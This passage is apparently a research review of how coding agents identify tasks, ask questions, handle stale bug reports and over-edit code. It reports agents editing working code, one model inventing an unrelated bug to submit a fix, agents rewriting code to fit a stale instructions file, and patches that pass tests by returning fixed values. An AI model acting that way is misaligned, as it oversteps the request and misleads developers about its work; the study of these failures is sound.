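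The disagreement between people suggests that part of the problem is unclear prompts. If a prompt doesn't show what the user intended, even a better model can't recover it from the text alone. A working agent can do better than these classifiers if it uses the earlier conversation and the repository, which the SWE-chat classifier was not given.

Understanding a request and acting on it are separate abilities. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Because the request named both the file and the job, the agent more likely failed in acting on it than in understanding it.

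In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied more than 36,000 sessions on the OpenHands web platform, where users could rate the agent's work with up to five stars. A language model read the user's messages and marked several kinds of failure. It found that the agent had misunderstood the user's intention in about 18% to 29% of the rated sessions, across the models and harness settings compared.

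In the examples in the model's instructions, the agent does the wrong kind of work. It rewrites a text when the user wanted a summary, or delivers full code when the user wanted a bullet-point outline. But the label covers any misunderstood goal, so the share of sessions with the wrong task type is probably lower. These are also shares of whole sessions, which typically contained about ten user messages. Ignoring an explicit instruction had a separate label and was more common, at 29% to 39%.

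The figures are uncertain because users rated only about 5% of sessions, those who did tended to send more messages, and the model used to find misunderstandings could detect one only if the user complained about it. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of detected misunderstandings, 18%, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4. But users gave GPT-5 lower ratings and sent it fewer messages, so some may have given up without explaining what was wrong.

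Showing users the agent's plan might help them catch a misunderstanding early. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the rate of misunderstood intentions was 22% with a visible plan and 28% without one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the user

An agent that cannot tell what type of work is wanted from the request or the repository can ask the user, but agents seldom do. In the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code, the agent stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46%. Pushback includes changes to the requirements and reports that the code is broken, so a question at the start would not have prevented all of it.

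*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well agents ask clarifying questions. The researchers took 750 small programming problems and wrote three unclear versions of each, for a total of 2,250 test items. The first version omits the goal. The second omits technical conditions, such as a list's sort order. The third replaces a precise term with a vague one.

Li and colleagues let agents question a simulated user, a script with prepared answers, and measured what share of the missing conditions each agent recovered and how many turns each condition took. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the conditions, in an average of 1.5 turns, while CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% but needed 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one thing and wait for the reply before identifying what else was missing.

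GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems when it had all the information it needed, and 8.9% when it had to guess. Vague terms caused the most trouble, with 6.7% of those problems solved. However, the instructions encouraged all eleven agents to ask questions, so the results do not show whether they would have asked unprompted. Every problem also required a function, so the agents never had to find out what type of work the user wanted.

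In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested clarifying questions on repository tasks. They removed information from SWE-bench Verified issues and let a separate model question a simulated user before the coding agent began. GPT-5 played the user and had the full issue. The table gives the results for 250 issues.

| What happened before the agent began | Questions per issue | Tasks solved |
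|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 asked | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask, did so | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The agent received the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the loss by asking three questions. Its training rewarded questions that were about useful information and that the user could answer. A user can supply an error message, for example, but probably not the internal state of a program. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than with no questions.

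In an earlier experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that error information predicted success better than expected behaviour did, which seems to contradict RealSWE. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and RealSWE kept the observed failure in every request, so it did not measure the effect of removing it. An agent may need the error to find the fault and the expected behaviour to choose the right repair.

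None of these experiments tested a question such as "Do you want a fix, or only a failing test?" Users should find this easy to answer because it is about what they want. The agent should still look at the code first, since the fault may not exist. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated client, similarly instructs its questioning agent to inspect the existing code, treat the code's behaviour as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants, and ask only about what remains open.

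Whether to ask depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose the agent's best reading is right with probability *p*, wrong work costs *L*, and a question that settles the matter costs *c*. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If the agent is 90% sure what kind of work is wanted and a mistake would waste an hour, a question is worth asking only if it delays the work by six minutes or less. If the developer has gone home, it could delay the work until morning.

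A benchmark without a simulated user has nobody to answer an agent's questions. In a harness like the one Bolin describes, asking a question ends the turn, and the scoring program finds no patch. A guess is sometimes right, so agents that guess score better than agents that ask. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks that reward only correct code.

An agent working alone on a real project can make a wrong guess about the request easier to undo. After the early steps that suit every interpretation, it could save the regression test and the repair as separate changes and state in its report which interpretation it assumed. A developer who wanted only the test could then discard the repair.

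## Can agents tell when no change is needed?

A stale bug report is a clearer test of task identification than a vague request. Its wording suggests a repair, but the agent can learn from the repository, without asking anyone, that none is needed. Gloaguen and colleagues gave such reports to coding agents, which made unneeded changes to working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

Agents that maintain real projects could often face this situation. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports. Duplicates are not necessarily stale, but once someone fixes a fault, every open report of it becomes stale.

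### How FixedBench works

Gloaguen and colleagues built their benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they applied the maintainers' fix to the repository and then gave the agent the original issue. In the main version, the agent can run the project's tests and may look at the latest commit, which is the fix, as a developer would.

A scoring program discards changes to tests, documentation and comments, and counts the run as a success only if no other changes remain. Even a harmless code edit therefore counts as a failure, so the score does not show whether an edit broke anything.

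The five models, current in early 2026, each ran in a harness from its own developer: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. No model left the code alone in more than 67% of tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues use the term *action bias* for the tendency to edit code that needs no change.

They also argue that their design avoids the problem of models having seen SWE-bench fixes in training, because the correct answer is to submit no fix. This is only partly true. A model that remembers the accepted fix cannot score by repeating it, but it may recognise the fix more easily in the code.

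### What the instructions change

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four prompts on two of the models. The default prompt contains only the issue text, so it doesn't tell the agent to edit anything. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code unchanged.

| Prompt | What it adds to the issue text | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
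| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Instructions to reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Instructions to reproduce the issue, then fix it if it is present, or report its absence and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking for an edit lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 24 points. A label naming the work would help an agent choose between a repair and a regression test, but here the label is wrong and leads the agent away from the evidence in the repository.

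The "reproduce" prompt did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Like the fixed workflows of early repair agents, it has no branch for a fault that is already gone, so an agent that follows it literally must still find something to fix after failing to reproduce the issue. The "abstain or fix" prompt adds this branch and raised the two models' rates by 15.5 and 28.0 points over the default. GPT-5.3 Codex showed a similar gain in Sorcar, an open-source harness, from 57.6% to 83.5%.

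The "abstain or fix" prompt did not make the agents worse at ordinary repairs. On repositories that still contained the bug, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% of tasks with the default prompt and 72.5% with "abstain or fix". GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% and 65.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Making the evidence easier to find had a smaller effect than changing the instructions. When the repository already contained a correct test for the issue, the default rates rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When Gloaguen and colleagues instead removed the project history and left the agents to install the software themselves, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Even then, the "abstain or fix" instruction raised them to 72.9% and 85.0%.

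More reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 65.8% at extra high. But the same model scored 60.5% at the highest setting in the main experiment, so repeated runs seem to vary by about as much as that increase.

An earlier pilot by ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, gave quite different rates. It used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 135 from newer, lesser-known projects, and none of its nine models did much better than 50%. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of tasks by default, 30% when told to reproduce the issue first, and 77% when told it could abstain. The default rate depends heavily on the tasks and the set-up, and it is unclear whether the "reproduce" prompt does harm. In both experiments, permission to abstain raised the rate more than anything else the researchers tried.

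### What the agents did before editing

In one pilot run, GPT-5.4 mini received a stale issue about code in the web framework Django that opens a PostgreSQL command line. It edited the code straight away, ran the relevant test afterwards, and submitted the unneeded change. When given the extra instruction, it tried to reproduce the issue first and left the code unchanged.

To see how common this pattern is, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 runs, defined ten categories of behaviour, and used GPT-5.4 to apply them to Sonnet 4.6's runs. The table compares the two outcomes under the default prompt.

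| Behaviour during the run | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the project history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the issue before any edit to the code | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Under the default prompt, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 70 of the 200 runs. By these percentages, it had acknowledged the existing fix in about 18 of those runs but not in the other 52, so most of the unneeded edits came from runs where the agent showed no sign of knowing the bug was gone.

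The other prompts reveal a second problem, which is that the agent sometimes edits the code even after acknowledging the existing fix. With "reproduce", Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so this happened in at least 28 runs. With "abstain or fix", it acknowledged the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. Permission to abstain changed what the agent did after it found the fix. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.4's labels had 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human labels.

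In 87.1% of the runs that changed code, Sonnet 4.6 fixed a problem other than the reported one, and in 47.1% it made a change that had no effect on the program's behaviour. In the pilot, the model GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then invented a bug in unrelated code and submitted a change to fix it.

### Partly fixed code

An agent could get a perfect score on the 200 tasks by never editing anything. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore also tested agents on 150 tasks that do need a change. For each one, they took a patch that GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, had written and that failed the hidden tests. They applied it to the repository and gave the agent the original issue. USEbench's partial-fix tasks use a similar setup.

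| Share of tasks | Sonnet 4.6, issue only | Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, issue only | GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix present, agent rightly left the code alone | 65.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Faulty fix present, agent wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Faulty fix present, agent solved the task | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

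The prompt that helped on correct code also made both agents wrongly abstain more often on faulty code. Wrong abstentions rose by 16.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini, well beyond the uncertainty in the figures, and by 10.6 points for Sonnet 4.6, where the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

The solve rates are low partly because the tasks are hard, as the set includes only tasks that GPT-5 nano failed. Without the faulty patch, Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24.4%. The patch therefore cut the solve rate by about two thirds for Sonnet 4.6 and by more than three quarters for GPT-5.4 mini, even under the default prompt.

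Under both prompts, the agents left the code alone at least as often when the fix was faulty as when it was correct. An agent that ignored the repository and decided at random would leave the code alone equally often in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, and those with faulty fixes are harder. Still, these figures give no sign that either agent could tell a complete fix from an incomplete one.

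The agents could tell a fixed bug from an untouched one. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65% of tasks when the correct fix was in place, but in at most 28% when the bug was untouched, since it solved 72% of those tasks. This may be because the agents looked for signs that somebody had dealt with the issue, such as a recent commit or the absence of the reported symptom. A faulty patch can produce the same signs, like the one that fixed the parser for an empty string but not for an empty file.

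Newer models also often misjudge finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents whether an implementation was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time.

Action bias, a general preference for acting, does not fully explain these results, because the agents left the code unchanged in more than 70% of the tasks that needed an edit. A benchmark has to score both unnecessary edits and missed edits to distinguish good judgement from a preference for editing or for doing nothing.

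*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that use general tools, such as email and travel booking, can tell when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes acting right in the first task and wrong in the second. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining, so a model's repair score may be a poor guide to how it handles a stale bug report.

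### Is training to blame?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful attempts. Most coding tasks at this stage require a change. ETH SRI argued in the report on the pilot that models have practised on millions of bug-fixing runs and earned rewards for patches, but not for concluding that no patch was necessary. If this is right, the "abstain or fix" prompt works because it redefines success to include doing nothing.

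The experiments fit this account. Changing the instructions helped much more than extra reasoning, and in some runs the agent edited code after acknowledging the fix. In the pilot, abstention correlated with how readily a model objects to nonsensical requests, but not with its SWE-bench score. However, neither experiment varied the training. Testing the explanation directly would require training copies of one model with and without tasks that reward an empty patch, then comparing how the copies handle correct, faulty and missing fixes.

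*Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (Doug Seven, 2026), a reply to the pilot, puts more weight on the request. "Fix this bug" asserts that there is a bug, and Seven compares the agent to a junior engineer who feels that returning without a change would be a failure. The effect of the "edit" prompt supports him. However, both models edited working code in more than a third of FixedBench tasks when the prompt contained only the issue. Seven could answer that a bug report also asserts a fault, and he accepts that models should learn to question a false premise. The two explanations are compatible, since training may be why models accept the premise so readily.

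Agents also act on false premises from other sources. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. Codex CLI never rewrote the existing code after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code. Claude Code never rewrote it, with or without the sentence.

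Some indirect evidence suggests that training matters. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured how much more of the function a model changed than that repair required, with zero meaning no excess. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. As in FixedBench, extra reasoning did not reliably help. When Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward small edits, the trained model's excess was 0.050 on kinds of fault not included in that training. Training can therefore teach a model to edit less, though this does not prove that ordinary training taught models to edit too much.

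A similar tendency exists outside coding. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that six models were good at recognising when a request needed a tool but much worse at recognising when it did not. They traced this to a built-in offset that favoured a tool call even when the models' internal signals for and against it were balanced. A bias towards action may therefore have broader causes than practice at fixing bugs.

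### Correct pull requests

FixedBench's agents received a report of a specific fault, whereas a review request asks the agent to find out whether there is any fault. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) included five correct pull requests in a larger study of repairs. Three models ran five times on each pull request in Claude Code, with instructions to review the change, fix any problems it introduced, and keep the change minimal.

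| Model | Runs that left the code alone | Runs with unneeded code edits | Runs that deleted the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 (64%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 |

Two of these models are newer than any in FixedBench, and both changed every correct pull request they were given. Fable 5.1, the largest, also changed the most code, averaging 21.6 lines compared with about 8 for the others. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they couldn't check suspected faults by experiment.

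In a second set-up, an external checker called CodeAssure compared each pull request with the project's rules, and the agent had to fix whatever the checker reported. It reported nothing on the five correct pull requests, and the agents edited no code in any of the 75 runs. But the instructions also differed between the set-ups. An agent told to fix reported problems has nothing to do when there are none, while an agent told to review a change must judge it for itself. Wynter acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the checker from that of the instructions. Her company makes CodeAssure, and the 75 runs covered only five pull requests.

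Agents still made unneeded edits when outside feedback always gave them something to act on. Wynter also gave Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic review, and each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs on the pull requests that were already correct.

Relying on a checker can also make an agent stop too early. In one faulty pull request, a function had gained a required parameter, which broke four existing calls to it, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku 4.5 repaired that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four in every run without the checker. As with "abstain or fix", how well a rule that prevents needless edits works depends on the quality of the check it uses.

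### Unneeded edits inside real fixes

An agent that correctly decides to make a repair must still decide how much code to change. Agents' patches are usually large. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the median system's successful patches contained about 122% more changed lines than the developers' patches. Size alone does not show whether the extra lines are useful.

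In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split patches into blocks of adjacent changed lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. In their worked example, the function `parse_date` raises an error on empty input when it should return `None`. An agent's patch contains four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debug message and a renamed variable. Only reverting the fix makes a test fail, so only that block is counted as needed.

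They applied this method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the edits that the tests did not require, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer might welcome, and only 21% were code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, mostly building features, code made up 58% of these edits.

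On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour. About 36% of the checked blocks matched the behaviour of the developers' patch, so the agent had probably written something useful that the tests did not cover. Another 45% changed the behaviour in a way that the developers' patch did not.

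Whether agents over-edit more than people depends on the measure. Judged by the tests alone, about 14% of the developers' code was unneeded, compared with 11% of the agents' code. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it behaved like the developers' patch, the unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. This second measure favours the developers because it uses their patch as the standard. On DeepSWE, where only the tests were available, roughly a fifth of the code was unneeded for both agents and developers.

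Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the repair and only 4% while exploring or reproducing the fault, so cleaning up after debugging would remove very little of it.

Asking the agent to check its own patch helped only a little. Goel and colleagues had each model justify every block of its patch, then removed the blocks it could not justify. About two thirds of the removed code was unneeded, but nearly two thirds of all the unneeded code remained. An automatic method removed any block that could be deleted without causing a failure in the agent's own tests or the project's existing ones, and it caught 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of the code it removed was needed, and about one patch in nine no longer solved its task.

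## Should the designer or the agent choose the workflow?

Builders of coding agents disagree about how much of a workflow to decide in advance and how much to leave to the model. In FixedBench, the researchers decided one step in advance by writing an "abstain or fix" prompt, which gave agents a choice between leaving the code alone and changing it. Without that prompt, agents could still leave working code alone, but they often changed it.

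### Fixed phases

Many repair agents of 2024, like AutoCodeRover, worked in phases that their designers had set in advance. Agentless locates the faulty code, writes repairs and then validates them. RepairAgent gives the model a little more freedom. It uses a finite-state machine, a set of named states with rules for moving between them, and the current state determines which tools the model may call.

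Applis and colleagues give several reasons for fixing the phases in advance. Doing so costs less and gives designers a definite point at which to add program analysis. AutoCodeRover, for example, can use spectrum-based fault localisation, which runs the tests and looks for code that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. Its designers could add this technique because they knew every run would include a search for the fault. Fixed phases also make a run easier to inspect. After a failed repair, a developer can check which function the search identified as faulty, and so find out whether the search or the patch went wrong.

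Early results supported simple designs. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) notes that Agentless scored higher and cost less than more complex agents on a smaller edition of SWE-bench.

A fixed workflow suits only one type of task, as AutoCodeRover showed. Such specialisation was common. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 106 studies, mostly from before mid-November 2024, of systems in which several agents work together. Code generation was the task in 46.2% of the studies, fault localisation in 9.4% and testing in 6.6%. The most common of 16 design patterns was role-based cooperation, in which each agent has a role, such as programmer or tester. MetaGPT, for instance, builds whole programs by following standard operating procedures that its designers wrote into the prompts.

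Cai and colleagues gave each study a single label, so their review cannot show how many of these systems handle several types of task. If a system both locates and repairs faults, they counted it only under "maintenance", not under locating faults or repairing them.

### Free loops

SWE-agent and CodeActAgent leave the order of steps to the model. SWE-agent provides commands for moving through files, such as `find_file`, `open` and `scroll_down`. CodeActAgent can run Python code and any shell command, edit files, and end the run. These tools work equally well for a repair, a regression test or an explanation, so a new type of task needs only a new prompt.

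Applis and colleagues object that such runs are hard to read, because a developer has to work out from a long list of commands where the search for the fault ended and the repair began. A designer also has no obvious place to add program analysis, and an agent that can run any command is a security concern.

Later harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, have nevertheless kept the free loop and improved what surrounds it. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another such harness, from Meta and Harvard. Its control loop is the same basic cycle of model and tool calls, and most of the design effort went into the tools and the memory. When the context grows too long, a separate model call summarises the older part, keeping the goals, decisions, errors and unfinished work. Another agent writes notes on each session, including the approaches that failed, for use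 in later sessions.

A model also did much of the design work. Given a description of the agent the developers wanted, this "meta-agent" wrote prompts and connected tools, tested the result on a set of tasks, and revised it until performance stopped improving. It did this before the agent received a real task. The coding model still chooses its own steps during a run.

Wong and colleagues compared harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, keeping the model the same in each row.

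| Model | Comparison harness | Tasks solved with it | Tasks solved with Confucius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's own | 56.0% | 59.0% |

The gain was 9.1 points in one case and two to three points in the others. The figures for the companies' own harnesses come from their system cards, so differences in set-up may account for part of the smaller gains. The results suggest that a designer can still improve a free loop considerably without prescribing the order of steps. They don't show how well the agent moves between task types, because nearly all SWE-bench Pro tasks are fixes or features.

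Another reason to avoid fixed workflows, according to people who build agents, is that models outgrow them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that the fallbacks his team had built for a weaker model became "shackles" once the model improved. Another expected context management and fast verification to remain useful after the next model release, but did not expect the same of shallower scaffolding. These are opinions rather than measurements, and developers still build specialised agents. Of the 80 people surveyed, 55% had built agents for specific tasks and 36% had built general-purpose ones.

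### How USEagent composes a workflow

Applis and colleagues looked for a middle position, in which the designers decide what happens inside each action and a language model decides which actions to use and in what order. They turned AutoCodeRover's phases into separate actions and added a few new ones. The model, which they call the Meta-Agent, sees the result of each action before choosing the next. It is unrelated to the meta-agent in Confucius, which works only at design time.

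| Action | What goes in | What comes out | Use of the shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRetrieval | A description of the task | Locations of relevant code | Adds the code locations |
| TestRetrieval | A description of the task | Locations of relevant tests | Reads the code locations and adds the test locations |
| Reproduction | A description of the task | A standalone test that reproduces the issue | Adds the test and its output |
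| ExecuteTests | A list of test files | A summary of the results | Reads the test locations and adds the command that runs the tests |
| EditCode | The desired change in behaviour and its location | A patch to the code or the tests | Reads both sets of locations and adds the patch |
| ReviewPatch | A reproduction test and a code patch | Approval or rejection | Reads both and adds an improved patch |
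| Terminate | The whole record | The final patch | None |

The Meta-Agent gives each action a goal and lets the action choose the method. It might ask EditCode to make a function accept empty input without specifying which lines to change. ExecuteTests searches a project's documentation to find out how to run its tests. Earlier repair agents usually needed a person to supply the test command for each project.

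The shared record is the *task state*:

*S* = (*L*c, *L*t, *R*exec, *DS*)

*L*c holds the locations of relevant code, and *L*t holds the locations of relevant tests. *R*exec holds the results of running tests against candidate patches. *DS* is the diff store, which keeps every patch the agent has written, including patches to tests. Because the store keeps patches separate, ExecuteTests can try different combinations of them, and EditCode can build on an earlier attempt.

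In each round, the Meta-Agent receives the task description *d*, the current state *S*ₜ and the output *o*ₜ₋₁ of the previous action, and chooses an action *a*ₜ. The action then returns its output and an updated state:

*a*ₜ = Meta-Agent(*d*, *S*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁)

(*o*ₜ, *S*ₜ₊₁) = *a*ₜ(*S*ₜ)

This is the ReAct loop with larger steps, since a single action may involve many searches or edits. The run ends when the Meta-Agent judges that a patch in the diff store solves the task and calls Terminate. If it hasn't called Terminate after 20 rounds, the harness stops the loop and prompts the model to pick one of the stored patches.

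Suppose the task is to write the body of a method, `split_fields`, that breaks a line of text into fields. The following run is invented, but its steps follow the order of an example that Applis and colleagues give for code generation.

| Round | Action | Result | Change to the task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CodeRetrieval | Finds the empty method and the function that calls it | *L*c lists both |
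| 2 | EditCode | Writes a first version of the body | *DS* gains patch 1 |
| 3 | TestRetrieval | Finds the file that tests similar methods | *L*t lists the file |
| 4 | EditCode | Writes tests for the new method | *DS* gains patch 2 |
| 5 | ExecuteTests | Applies both patches, and the test for an empty line fails | *R*exec records the failure |
| 6 | EditCode | Starts from patch 1 and handles the empty line | *DS* gains patch 3 |
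| 7 | ExecuteTests | Applies patches 2 and 3, and every test passes | *R*exec records the pass |
| 8 | Terminate | Returns patch 3 | None |

No designer wrote this sequence for code generation. If the tests had failed again in round 7, the Meta-Agent could have edited the code once more, looked for other callers of the method, or gone back to patch 1.

The available actions still limit what the agent can do. Every run ends in a patch, so the agent has no suitable action when a developer asks why the parser crashes. Stale bug reports are also a problem, because an agent that finds nothing to repair may reach round 20 with only a few speculative edits in the diff store, and the harness then prompts the model to choose among them.

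### What the order of actions shows

Applis and colleagues recorded which action USEagent chose at each step. Most repair runs began with Reproduction and went on to CodeRetrieval, while most regression-test runs began with TestRetrieval and moved straight to editing a test. Both kinds of run then settled into alternating between EditCode and ExecuteTests. The researchers conclude that the agent configures its own workflow.

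That conclusion holds only in a narrow sense, because the task description named the type. A short script that looked up the name and started one of two fixed sequences would have produced much the same pattern. The record does show that a model can turn a type name into a sensible order of steps, which saves a designer from writing a workflow for each type. It is not evidence that USEagent can recognise a task's type when the description doesn't name it, or that it changes its workflow for individual tasks within a type.

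Some regression-test runs departed from the pattern by using Reproduction, which writes a script for the whole program, although the task required a test of one unit. In the cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent later turned the script into a unit test. A fixed sequence for regression tests would probably not have included writing this script first. Doing so may have helped the agent understand the fault, or it may have been unnecessary. Finding out would require comparing the success rates of runs that did this with those that didn't.

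### What USEagent gained and lost

The comparison between USEagent and AutoCodeRover comes closest to testing the effect of letting the model choose the order of steps, because USEagent reuses many of AutoCodeRover's components and ran on the same model. On 500 repair tasks, USEagent scored 45.6% and AutoCodeRover scored 46.2%. Chance alone could move either score by about four points, so the two are level. Letting the model choose the order had no visible effect on repairs.

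The score may miss a benefit, because some patches pass the tests without meeting the real requirement, for instance by returning a fixed value for the inputs the tests use. Applis and colleagues found this problem in 13.6% of the successful USEagent repairs they inspected, whereas an earlier study of AutoCodeRover had reported 31%. They attribute the improvement partly to ExecuteTests. If they are right, that part of the improvement came from a new action, which a designer could also have added to a fixed workflow. Both percentages also depend on human judgement, and the inspectors may have applied different standards.

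USEagent had a clearer lead over CodeActAgent, with 33.3% of all tasks against 26.8%. But CodeActAgent also chooses its own steps, so this comparison says nothing about fixed and free workflows. It pits seven large actions and a structured record against single commands and an ordinary history. Several other things differed as well:

- CodeActAgent received a separate prompt template for each task type.
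- The researchers used the general version of CodeActAgent. OpenHands also had a version specialised for SWE-bench, which they believe was behind its higher scores on the public leaderboard.
- USEagent could take 20 rounds, but a round may contain many model calls. CodeActAgent had limits of its own, and the two agents may have done very different amounts of work.
- USEagent cost an average of $3.65 per task, while Applis and colleagues give no cost for CodeActAgent.

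Any of these could account for part of the lead.

### When the agent should start again

The partial-fix tasks revealed a weakness in how USEagent chose its steps. Applis and colleagues found that when the failed patch supplied with a task was in the wrong place, USEagent kept making small changes to it and rerunning the tests, even when no change at that location could have solved the problem.

Here the agent failed to revise its workflow. To recover, it would have had to treat the repeated test failures as evidence that it was editing the wrong location, call CodeRetrieval again and write a new patch on clean code. USEagent's design allows this, since the Meta-Agent may call any action at any time. But that freedom is of little use when the model doesn't notice that it should change course, and in this case it kept choosing EditCode and ExecuteTests.

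Newer agents with free loops seem to have a similar problem. In FixedBench, a faulty patch also sharply lowered their solve rates. In many of those failures, the agent wrongly chose to change nothing rather than making fruitless edits, but in both cases it gave too much weight to existing work.

Letting an agent start over may help. When Applis and colleagues allowed five separate attempts, USEagent solved 30.4% of a sample of partial-fix tasks, compared with 8.0% of the full set in one attempt. CodeActAgent solved only 8.7% of the same sample. These percentages match 7 and 2 solved tasks out of 23, so the difference between the agents is uncertain. Some of the improvement would also come from luck, as it would on any set of tasks when an agent gets more attempts. But a new attempt does discard the previous attempt's edits, which the Meta-Agent rarely did by itself.

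Applis and colleagues suggest having a reasoning model read the record of the run and decide when to go back. A fixed rule would be simpler. For example, after three failed edits at one location, the harness could remove the patch and require a new search. The model would still choose most of its steps, and the designer's rule would apply only where models are known to get stuck.

### Do more agents help?

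Some designers divide a task among several agents, each with its own role. Astekin and colleagues tested whether this improves results on five software tasks. They compared querying a model directly with using one agent, two agents, or four agents in a set sequence. For code generation, the four roles were an analyst who interprets the task, a programmer, a moderator who reviews the code, and a review board that makes the final assessment.

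The table gives the range of average scores across the four set-ups. The last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the set-up had no effect.

| Task | Lowest to highest score | Best set-up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python functions | 94.2 to 96.8 | Direct query | 0.83 |
| Recognising badly structured code | 40.0 to 42.8 | Direct query | 0.08 |
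| Detecting security flaws | 35.6 to 55.4 | Four agents | 0.02 |
| Extracting templates from log messages | 26.1 to 34.5 | Direct query | 0.67 |
| Finding anomalies in logs | 5.5 to 7.5 | Direct query | 0.28 |

The set-up made a clear difference only in detecting security flaws, mainly because the two-agent set-up did badly. Four agents scored 55.4 and a direct query 49.7, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On average, four agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a direct query and took 6.07 times as long.

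Changing the prompt could matter far more than adding agents. Adding three worked examples to the prompt for extracting log templates raised accuracy from 3.4% to 54.3%.

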